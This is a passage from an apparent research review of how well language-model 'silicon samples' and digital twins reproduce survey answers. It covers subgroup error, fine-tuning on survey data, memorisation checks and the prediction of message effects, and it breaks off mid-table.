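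Real simulations can have larger errors for subgroups than for the whole population. In an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) used GPT-3.5 to simulate 17,673 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans, on 30 policy questions. GPT-3.5's estimates of total support were off by 10 points on average, but its estimates by party were off by 18 points for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. Weighted by group size, the party errors average 21 points, so about half of the error cancelled out in the total.

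### Worse than giving every group the average

In the example, someone who knew only the national figure of 50% could guess it for both groups and be off by 10 points each time, half the simulation's error. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with this kind of guess and found that their answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group. The human data came from ten high-quality surveys in the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The groups were based on sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

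Researchers can't calculate the survey average without human answers, but it is an easy baseline to match. A simulation that gets the total right can make the differences between groups up to twice as large as they really are and still do no worse than the average. It does worse only if it more than doubles the differences, reverses them, or gets the overall level wrong. Other studies have found each of these errors.

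Chen and colleagues found that simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large. They tested two Claude models and two Llama models on 10 questions about American social attitudes and 16 about values in 63 countries. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% among simulated Americans. They also used the simulated answers to find the group with the strongest view on each question, as a company might when deciding whom to target. They got the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. On the questions about values, up to 41% of comparisons showed a simulated gap of at least 25 points where the real groups differed by 10 points or less.

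*Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that some of the eleven models it covers reversed differences between real groups. With six of them, simulated Americans of Mexican origin were less likely than those of English origin to say that American ancestry is important for being truly American. Among real respondents, those of Mexican origin were more likely to say so. A conventional statistical model trained on respondents' answers reversed none of the differences.

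In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which used Korean personas, the simulation got both the overall level of responses and the differences between groups wrong. Its figures for demographic groups were off by 29 points on average. Even on the question with the smallest errors, it ordered groups correctly in only 10 of 22 comparisons, about as many as guessing would. On that question, simulated people aged 60 and over were the least supportive group, at 32%, but in the human survey 53% of that age group were supportive, a higher share than among people under 30.

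Adding a description of the person to the prompt may not make a model's answers match real ones more closely. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two open models with and without persona prompts on more than 70,000 answers from the American part of the World Values Survey. The persona prompts brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match worse. Results for most questions barely changed, and most of the decline was in a few questions and some under-represented groups.

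Simulations also predict individuals no better than simple statistics do. Chen and colleagues built a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On the American questions, the table was right 59% of the time, the same as the best language model, while an ordinary regression reached 62%. On the international questions, the table was right for 39% of people, while no language model exceeded 28%.

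### Which groups come out worst

The digital twins in Pew's 2026 test made errors especially often for Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026) adds in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

In the draft by Shor and colleagues, all 31 models in the table of errors by party had a larger median error for Republicans than for Democrats. Median errors ranged from 19 to 34 points for Republicans and from 8 to 21 points for Democrats. The table includes both small open models and commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini. The draft's abstract gives the number of models as 18, not 31.

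Shor and colleagues also tested the claim that simulation is most useful for groups that are hard to survey. Their answer is a firm no, and they give Black Republicans as an example. Their figures for GPT-3.5 are more mixed than that:

| Group | Real respondents | Average error, in points | Issues with the right majority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
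| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The average error for Black Republicans was slightly smaller than for white Republicans, so GPT-3.5 was bad at simulating Republicans in general. But it identified the majority view of Black Republicans on only half the issues, no better than guessing. Sampling error may explain some of those misses, because a percentage based on 121 people has a margin of error of about nine points. Ratto's study provides stronger evidence against simulating rare groups. The models it tested were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

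Simulated figures for any group can also shift for trivial reasons. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders. Support for a policy varied by 6 to 20 points between the lowest and highest runs, depending on the question, and ranged from 21% to 41% on one abortion question. These ranges compare the two most extreme of 100 runs. Typical variation was smaller, with a standard deviation between 1.3 and 4 points, and some of it may be randomness in the model's answers. Still, a researcher who runs a simulation once cannot tell whether the result is typical.

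### Familiar questions and an election

Simulations do best on questions that pollsters ask often. Verasight, which sells human surveys, reports this pattern for a system it calls THESEUS. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

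Its errors were again larger for subgroups: 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the topline. If the true share is near 50%, a random sample of $n$ people will miss it by about $40/\sqrt{n}$ points on average. A pollster could therefore expect to match the topline error by asking about 37 randomly chosen adults, and the error for Democrats by asking about eight randomly chosen Democrats. Real pollsters rarely get truly random samples, so they would need more people, but probably not many more.

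In most of these tests, the model may have read the human results during training. Forecasting an election that has not happened yet avoids this problem. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts for 14 races, made five weeks before election day with GPT-6-sol, one of OpenAI's newest models. The researchers drew 1,000 personas for each state and had the model estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. They compared the forecasts and the polling averages from the same day with the preliminary results.

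| 14 Senate races | Silicon samples | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the candidates | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Part of the error comes from the lean towards Republicans, which the polls shared to a lesser degree. Without that lean, the errors would have been about 6 points for the silicon samples and 5 for the polls, cutting the polls' advantage by about half. Fourteen races in a single year are also too few to establish a difference of this size. Still, the simulations were less accurate than the polls on a kind of question that should suit them. They also relied on human data to get that close, since Verasight had adjusted the mix of personas to match the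 2024 election result and Pew's figures on party identification.

Verasight compared the simulated votes of demographic groups with a large poll of voters. The simulation usually got the direction of the divides between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made them too small. It was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. GPT-3 also simulated independents poorly in 2020, so the difficulty with voters who lack a firm party loyalty remains after six years of progress in AI.

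### Right answers from the wrong people

A silicon sample could match a group's overall answers to every question and still contain no one who resembles a real member, because the simulated respondents combine answers in ways real people don't. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure of this problem called the respondent coverage gap. They treat each respondent as a list of 100 answers. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers, so two people who disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions are 0.20 apart.

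For each real person $u$, they find the distance $\delta(u;G)$ to the most similar simulated respondent and the distance $\delta(u;H)$ to the most similar other real person. The respondent coverage gap is

$$\text{RCG}=\frac{P_{95}\,[\delta(u;G)]}{P_{95}\,[\delta(u;H)]}$$

where $P_{95}$ is the distance that 95% of the real people do not exceed. This puts the focus on the people whom the sample represents worst. If the figure is 0.20 among real people and 0.25 between real and simulated ones, the gap is 1.25. A score of 1 means that the simulated respondents are as close to the real ones as a second human sample would be.

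Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models on two American surveys. For each of several hundred groups, such as women in their thirties, they compared 100 simulated members with 100 real ones. They made the same comparison for members generated by two simple statistical methods. One method draws each answer independently, using the real group's percentages for that question. The other, a copula, also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers is correlated in the real group.

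| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six models, percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Six models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, even though independent draws can easily combine contradictory answers, such as being devout and being an atheist. The main reason is that independent draws start from the group's true percentages, which the models are not given. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human percentages, all six did better than independent draws. The models' answers therefore contain some information about which opinions go together, but less than the copula takes from the human data.

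The comparison favours the statistical methods, which used survey answers from the same people they had to match and can't be used without a survey. They show how far the models fall short, and the shortfall is hard to remove. With 10,000 simulated respondents per group, the three models tested at that size still scored above 1, while independent draws fell to almost exactly 1. Among the six models, the larger ones did not consistently do better. Kumagae and Kaneko also tried two more powerful models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on some of the groups. Both did slightly better than independent draws on the election survey, but no model or setting beat the copula.

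The models also failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B and two Google models produced respondents clustered around typical people, leaving unusual people without a counterpart. On the election survey, the other three models produced respondents unlike anyone in the human sample.

### Why some studies find exaggeration and others compression

Studies disagree about whether simulations exaggerate or understate differences between groups. Variance collapse is a separate issue, which concerns differences within a group.

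| Study | What the simulation covered | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (Pew) | American public opinion | Exaggerated |
| Chen and colleagues | Social attitudes and values | Exaggerated two- to fourfold |
| Shor and colleagues | Policy views, by party | Exaggerated by nearly every model |
| Verasight (THESEUS) | Poll questions, by party | Compressed towards an even split |
| Verasight (Senate) | Votes | Right direction, compressed |
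| Ratto | Seven subjects | Either, depending on the subject |
| *Necessary for What?* | Circumstances and attitudes | Circumstances mostly right, attitudes flattened or reversed |

Findings probably differ partly because the real gaps between groups vary in size. If 95% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans vote for the Democratic candidate, the gap is 90 points. A simulation can exaggerate it by only 10 points but can shrink it by 90. Liberals and conservatives barely differ in their confidence in banks, so a simulation can exaggerate that gap far more than it can shrink it. Studies of voting will therefore tend to find that simulations shrink gaps, while studies with many questions on which groups agree will tend to find that simulations exaggerate them.

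The match also depends on the subject of the question. Ratto found that models erased differences in reported lived experience, such as access to services, but widened differences by education, sex and race on other questions. *Necessary for What?* suggests that models preserve differences in circumstances that follow closely from the income, age and education stated in the persona prompt. Access to services depends less directly on these traits, which may be why the two studies differ.

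Differences in method explain less than one might expect. Always giving a group's most common answer exaggerates differences between groups, and the Senate forecasts avoided this by using probabilities. But Chen and colleagues also asked their models for probabilities. This made the overall figures much more accurate, and in the best case almost identical to the human ones, but the models still greatly overstated how well identity predicts opinion.

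Finally, Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A researcher therefore cannot correct subgroup figures by shrinking or stretching all the differences by a fixed amount, because the right adjustment depends on the question and the model.

### The best results so far

The strongest evidence in favour of simulated subgroups comes from an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025 by giving GPT-4.1 that person's demographic traits and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. The researchers publicly registered these predictions in July 2026, before the new survey began, so the model could not have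 seen the results.

After 1,161 residents had answered, Bafna and colleagues checked whether the simulated answers ranked the questions in the same order as the real ones. They ranked the questions by average answer, then by how far one group's answers were above or below another's. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. To see how well any method could do, they also split the real respondents randomly in half and compared the two halves.

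| Ranking of the 22 questions by | Simulation | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| City compared with county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black compared with white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers compared with unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation predicted differences between city and county about as well as the human data allow. Its correlation for the average answer was 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers. Memory of earlier surveys doesn't explain the result. When the researchers left out the ten questions that had appeared in 2024, the simulation's correlation rose to 0.80.

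These results concern the order of the differences rather than their size, so they are consistent with the failures elsewhere. A researcher could have learned which questions would divide Black and white residents, and usually in which direction, but not by how much. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the difference alone, only the city-county comparison remained significant, and the correlation for race was −0.05. The distribution of simulated answers differed significantly from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones.

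The failure on ideology may be specific to the survey. Most of the questions were about local matters such as shops, windows and travel, on which liberals and conservatives hardly differed, so even the two halves of the human sample agreed poorly. The simulation also underestimated how much people don't know. It predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about the neighbourhood of Homeland, but the real figure was 56%.

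Each simulated respondent was based on 258 real answers, far more information than the handful of traits in most persona prompts. The success in Baltimore therefore doesn't show how well a model would do with only a label such as "Black Republican".

### A test that would settle the matter

The Baltimore study comes close to the test the debate needs. Such a test would use questions nobody has asked before, so the answers could not be in the model's training data. Researchers would register the model, the prompt and every prediction before interviewing anyone. They could do this cheaply with any survey that adds new questions each year.

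The predictions should include each group's percentage, the size of the differences between groups, and the order of the groups. Checking them would require a larger human sample. Estimating a group's percentage to within 5 points takes almost 400 of its members, and the Baltimore survey had only 51 unemployed people. The test would also need more than 22 questions, because with only 22 the true correlation for the average answer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.90.

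Researchers should then compare the simulation with simple alternatives. One is to give every group the survey average, which was more accurate than the models in Ratto's study. Another is to use each group's answers to the most similar question in an earlier survey. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) found that three recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, did not always do better than a method based only on how similar the questions are in meaning. A researcher with no earlier data could compare the simulation with a pilot survey of 50 people from each group, whose results would be off by about 6 points on average.

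How accurate a simulation must be depends on its use. To help choose survey questions, it only has to rank them better than other methods do. To justify publishing a figure for a group such as Black Republicans or women over 65, it would have to predict that group's answers to new questions more accurately than the overall survey average does, and with more than one model.

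## Whether richer data or training makes the simulations faithful

Most of the simulations described so far gave a general-purpose model a short list of traits, so more data about each person or training on survey answers might remove their errors. That would make simulation more useful to researchers, and also to any manipulator who needs accurate forecasts. If the errors persist despite both, the risk of such manipulation is further off.

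### Five hundred answers per person

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four rounds, which took each person almost two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and risk, and well-known psychology experiments. To build a twin, they put a person's answers into the prompt and told the model to answer further questions as that person.

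They tested the twins on 88 questions whose answers they had left out of the prompt. The participants answered these questions twice, and their second answers matched their first with an accuracy of 81.7%. The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, or 88% of the participants' own. This measure gives partial credit for near misses, so on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 83%.

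Random guessing scored 59.2% on the same questions, which is 72% of people's own consistency, so the twins' 88% is less impressive than it sounds. The twins covered only 56% of the distance between random guessing and people's own consistency. Anthis and colleagues have a similar reservation about the 85% reported for interview-based simulations, since someone who gave the most common answers would also do much better than chance.

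In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the twins a harder test by running 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 of the same people. They compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job, and also tried prompts with less information.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
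|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The model achieved nearly nine-tenths of the twins' advantage over random answers without any information about the person. Using the 500 answers instead of 14 demographic traits did not make the twins significantly more accurate, and it raised the correlation only to about 0.2. Correlations were even lower for political questions and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than another.

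Twins can have an accuracy of 75% and a correlation of only 0.2 because accuracy measures how close their answers are to people's real ones, not how well they capture the differences between people. Suppose two people with the same demographic traits rate how little control they feel they have over their lives, and one answers 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Twins that both answer 3 are off by only one point each, but they don't show which person feels less in control. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are equally accurate, but their correlation is much better because they put the two people in the right order.

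Social scientists usually want to know how people differ, such as who is more likely to support a candidate, so the correlation matters more to them. Park and colleagues reported higher correlations for their interview-based simulations, but calculated them across questions for each person. A simulation can score well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with.

### Five distortions

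Peng and colleagues grouped the twins' errors into five distortions and proposed a way to measure progress on each.

| Distortion | What the twins did | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes | The same spread as among people |
| Stereotyping | Gave answers closer to those of demographics-only twins than to those of the real people | Answers closer to the real people's |
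| Representation bias | Were more accurate for educated, well-off and politically moderate people | Equal accuracy for all groups |
| Ideological bias | Trusted other people more, and accepted hiring algorithms more readily | Errors that do not all lean the same way |
| Hyper-rationality | Knew too much and made too few mistakes | Human rates of error on new questions |

The twins already showed hyper-rationality in the first study. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54, compared with about 10% of the people.

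The 500 answers are of limited value partly because they don't contain enough information about how people will respond in new studies, and a better model can't make up for that. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, to predict those responses from people's earlier answers. Unlike the twins, XGBoost could learn from other participants' responses to the same new question. Even with 650 participants to learn from, its correlation with people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins matched the correlation that XGBoost reached with about 180 participants, which is impressive for a method that needs no answers to the new question.

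Choosing more relevant information about a person may help more than adding extra information. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, cite a 2023 study in which a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, reports that richer persona descriptions can even make simulations less faithful by pushing answers in a progressive direction.

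Interviews may be a better source than questionnaires. In their 2026 revision, Park and colleagues applied the five measures to their own simulations. The answers from simulations built from people's interviews and survey answers were closer to the participants' answers than to the model's defaults, whereas those from Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the defaults. The two results are hard to compare because Park and colleagues used a newer model and tested it mostly on long-established survey questions, while Peng and colleagues wrote many new ones.

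### What training on a group's answers teaches a model

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so that it makes better use of the same persona prompt. What it learns depends on what the training treats as correct. Take the earlier group in which 55% agree with a statement, 30% are neutral and 15% disagree. A researcher could train the model on the most common answer alone, with a penalty of $-\log q_{\text{agree}}$, where $q_{\text{agree}}$ is the probability that the model gives to "agree". Or she could fit the model to the whole distribution by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

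$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are again the real shares and the model's probabilities. The table gives the penalty under each method for a model that reproduces the true proportions and for one that answers 90%, 8% and 2%.

| What the training treats as correct | Penalty for 55-30-15 | Penalty for 90-8-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Agree" only | 0.60 | 0.11 |
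| The whole distribution | 0.00 | 0.43 |

Training on the distribution of a group's answers penalises variance collapse, which training on the most common answer rewards. Training on each member's answer in turn would also lead to 55-30-15, since it uses the same penalty as pre-training, but it requires records of individuals. Fitting the distribution directly requires only the group's percentages, which pollsters often publish.

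Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* to train four open models on SubPOP, a dataset they built from the answers of 22 American groups to 3,229 Pew questions. They argue that surveys suit this purpose because surveys record which group gave each answer, which ordinary text rarely does. They tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from surveys left out of training and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey.

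They report that, compared with the best alternative method, training reduced the Wasserstein distance from the real answers by 32% to 46% on the Pew questions and by 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey. The largest model's distance on the Pew questions fell from 0.138 to 0.094. Spreading answers evenly over all the options gives a distance of 0.178, and redrawing a sample from the real respondents gives 0.031. The trained model's distance was therefore still about three times what sampling noise would explain.

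The improvement extended to age groups, which were not among the 22 groups used in training. For these, training closed about 45% of the gap between one model's original error and sampling noise, almost as much as for the groups it had trained on. After training, the answers also matched a particular group less well as the education level in the persona prompt moved further from the group's own. Before training, changing the education level in the prompt had no sensible effect on the match.

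More survey data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training data produced about three-quarters of the improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that bringing one model's distance down from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions with the same number of groups.

### How much of the gain is about the group

A trained model could improve just by learning how people in general answer surveys, for example that few choose the most extreme option. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They trained seven open models on World Values Survey data from 46 countries. They left some questions and other countries out of training, including all eight African countries in their data. Their score is 1 when the simulated and real distributions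 are identical.

Training raised the average score of one small instruction-trained model, Llama 3, from 0.613 to 0.823. The trained model scored 0.88 to 0.89 for new countries on questions used in training, but only about 0.78 on new questions. Researchers most want to simulate answers to new questions, which are harder because the training data includes no other country's answers to them. On a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, the score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the countries.

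Cao and colleagues then replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The trained Llama model's average score fell only from 0.823 to 0.786, so more than four-fifths of the gain from training remained. Across the seven models, the share that remained ranged from about half to nine-tenths. The models had learned more about survey answers in general than about particular countries, and their predictions still differed less between countries than real answers do. Cao and colleagues advise against using even the trained models to simulate survey results today.

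Their results do suggest that training on the survey can repair the damage that instruction training does to the spread of opinion. Before training on the survey, the raw version of Llama 3 was well ahead of the instruction-trained version, scoring 0.765 compared with 0.613. Afterwards, the raw version scored 0.812 and the instruction-trained version 0.823.

Researchers have also trained models on the results of experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On experiments left out of the training, the best model matched the distribution of human responses 26% better than it had before training, and 13% better than GPT-4o. When the training included some conditions of an experiment, the match on its other conditions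 improved by 71%. That is an easier test, since the model has already seen how people answered the same questions. Training reduced a measure of unequal treatment of demographic groups by only 10.6%.

Centaur is a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that its developers trained on 160 psychology experiments. According to Anthis and colleagues, it explains from just under 10% to over 90% of the variation in human behaviour, depending on the task. Its training did not carry over to digital twins. The twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur performed worse than twins built on GPT-4.1, though the prompt format may partly explain this.

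### Taiwan, Turkey and South Korea

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested whether a model can use some of a person's opinions to predict others. They gave three open models each respondent's answers to 28 questions from a Taiwanese election survey, along with five demographic facts. The models had to predict the respondent's answers to 14 other questions, and the prompt included the national percentages for each of those questions.

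The best model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer and 58.3% for a random forest (a standard statistical method) trained on about 960 other respondents. The language model's result is respectable, since it achieved almost half of the random forest's improvement over the most-common-answer baseline without any such training. But when predicting where people placed themselves between independence and unification with China, the central question in Taiwanese politics, the three models averaged 23% and the random forest 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models give noncommittal answers on such a sensitive subject.

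The random forest's answers also varied less than people's, and less than those of two of the three language models. Some variance collapse therefore comes from predicting each person's most likely answer, regardless of the method.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* compares two ways of simulating Turkish opinion. The first asks the model directly for the population's distribution of answers, and the second simulates people one at a time, using the real answers of 2,414 survey respondents. For a past national election, the direct estimate was closer to the official result (a total variation distance of 0.051) than the respondents' own stated party preferences were (0.095). The people simulated one at a time gave the largest party 88.0% of the vote, more than double its real share of 42.6%.

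The likely explanation is that the direct estimate repeated a published result the model had memorized, while the simulated individuals converged on one answer. If so, neither method simulated the electorate. The American twins also varied too little, so the lack of variation is not limited to Turkey. The study did not include the same election test in a Western country.

Memorised facts also go out of date. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, simulated South Koreans' use of digital services with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and a Korean model, EXAONE, with average errors of 14 to 19 points. Gemini overestimated how many people had used generative AI, and Kim and Cho think this may be because the survey and the model's knowledge date from different times. Applying a correction based on one year's survey to the next year's simulation reduced the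 error, but did no better than simple alternatives such as reusing the earlier survey's figures.

### Telling simulation from memory

A model trained on a poll's results can repeat them, which looks like simulation until opinion shifts or a researcher asks a new question. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* cites a count in which only one of 53 studies had controlled for this problem.

The surest check is a question that people answer only after the model's training has ended, as in the Baltimore study. Researchers can also run a new version of a famous experiment, as Peng and colleagues did with the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one, which suggests that they were repeating a published finding.

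Another check is to change the prompt in a way that should not affect the answers. Some researchers change a relevant fact and treat the shift in the answers as evidence of reasoning. In the Turkish study, a relevant change moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant one moved it by 1.49, so the model was reacting to changes in the prompt whether or not they were relevant.

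The Turkish study also described people by five of their values and had models predict ten other attitudes. These predictions matched the real distribution better than predictions from demographic descriptions did, by about 3 points out of 100. The models could have memorised the national percentages in either case, so the extra accuracy probably came from the connections between a person's opinions rather than from memory.

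Neither Suh and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the answers used to test them, but the pre-training data may have included the published results. Memorisation alone cannot explain the whole gain from fine-tuning, because the models without fine-tuning had the same pre-training data. However, fine-tuning may have made memorised figures easier to retrieve.

### Whether larger and newer models do better

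Training a model on survey answers helps more than making it larger. In Suh and colleagues' tests, the largest model had 70 billion parameters, and its distance from the real answers was 0.138 with a persona prompt alone. A model a tenth of that size reached 0.106 after training on survey answers. Cao and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among their trained models, and in Taiwan a model with 27 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 120 billion.

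Newer models have not brought large gains either. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither produced better twins than the older GPT-4.1. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* cites SimBench, a 2026 benchmark that combines 20 datasets. The best model on it scored about 41 out of 100, and giving models more computing time per answer did not improve the results. One reason may be that developers train general-purpose models to answer correctly, while a faithful simulation has to reproduce people's ignorance and mistakes.

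Errors about groups seem more likely to shrink than errors about individuals. Anyone with enough survey tables can train a small open model to match groups' opinions better than a much larger model that is only prompted. But more than 500 answers from a person barely helped to predict that person's next answer. A manipulator can expect cheaper and more accurate estimates of what groups think well before a digital twin reliably simulates a particular voter.

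For individuals, progress would mean that twins' answers to new questions correlate with people's answers at well above 0.29, a level XGBoost failed to reach. For groups, the strongest sign of progress would be a trained model that loses most of its advantage when the prompt names the wrong group, because that would mean its accuracy depends on having learned how groups differ.

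## Whether a simulated audience can identify the messages that change minds

A simulation that gets people's opinions wrong may still predict how much a message will change them. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a large collection of past experiments. The team published a revised version in *Nature* as *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026).

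### Seventy experiments replayed with GPT-4

The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. In a typical experiment of this kind, some participants read a message, others read a different one or none, and all of them then answer the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical respondent, the text from one condition and a survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They did this for a representative mix of people in each condition. The predicted effect is the difference between the average simulated answers:

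$$\hat\tau=\bar{\hat y}_{\text{message}}-\bar{\hat y}_{\text{no message}}$$

If simulated support for a policy averages 38% without the message and 46% with it, the predicted effect is 8 points. Real support without the message might be 50%, but if the simulation underestimates both averages by 12 points, the predicted effect is still correct.

The two versions of the study draw on slightly different data:

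| | Working paper (2024) | *Nature* version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Survey experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Effects | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| Megastudies | 9, with 346 effects | 15, with 606 effects |
| GPT-4 compared with human forecasters | As accurate or better | About as accurate |

In the working paper, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.85. GPT-4's training data might have included reports of some of the experiments, so the researchers separately analyzed those that had not been published when the data was collected. For these the correlation was 0.90, so memorization does not explain the result. In the *Nature* version, accuracy again remained high for unpublished experiments, and well-known open-weight models, which anyone can download, also made good predictions.

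GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. In a commentary on the *Nature* version, the economist Steve Bickley writes that its predictions were around twice the real effects. Correlation does not measure this error. Suppose three messages raise support by 2, 4 and 6 points and a simulation predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is 1, but the predictions are off by 2, 4 and 6 points, the same errors as predicting that no message has any effect. The simulation is still good enough for someone who only wants to find the best of the three messages, because it ranks them correctly.

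The megastudies were also harder to predict, with lower correlations than the 70 survey experiments, though still comparable with those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy is a very large experiment that compares many interventions aimed at the same outcome, such as dozens of messages encouraging vaccination. The megastudies are the more relevant test for anyone choosing a message, because a campaign has to choose among messages that all argue for the same thing. Across 70 experiments on different subjects, a model can score well just by separating strong treatments from weak ones.

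### What a given accuracy is worth

The value of an imperfect ranking depends on how many messages there are to choose from. Suppose the effects of the candidate messages follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predictions correlate with them at $r$. The message with the highest prediction then has an expected effect of

$$\mu+r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is how far the best of $n$ random draws from a standard bell curve lies above its mean, on average. For 100 messages, $m_n$ is about 2.5. The table takes an average effect of 3 points and a standard deviation of 1.

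| Correlation | Chance of picking the better of two messages | Expected effect of the pick from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 points |
| 0.1 | 53% | 3.3 points |
| 0.3 | 60% | 3.8 points |
| 0.5 | 67% | 4.3 points |
| 0.85 | 82% | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 100% | 5.5 points |

Even with a correlation of 0.3, the chosen message is a quarter more effective than a random one, for the price of running a model. But this comparison overstates the simulation's benefit to a campaign, because staff would not choose at random and GPT-4 predicted only about as well as pooled human forecasters. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, so an experienced campaigner could still gain something from the model.

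### Ranking messages without knowing the groups

In the working paper, GPT-4 predicted effects about equally well within different subgroups. Bickley notes that the *Nature* version found broadly good accuracy across groups, with somewhat higher accuracy for white and Republican samples. The Republican result is surprising because models usually predict Republicans' opinions less accurately than Democrats'. The ability to predict a group's opinions seems to be separate from the ability to predict how far a message will change them.

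Predictions of how effects differ between groups were much less accurate. In the working paper, the correlations between predicted and measured differences ranged from −0.03 to 0.16, depending on the groups compared. After the researchers adjusted for noise in the human data, the range was 0.17 to 0.55. Few of the effects differed by group.

These results are compatible, as an invented example shows:

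| Message | Real effect on Democrats | Real effect on Republicans | Simulated effect on both |
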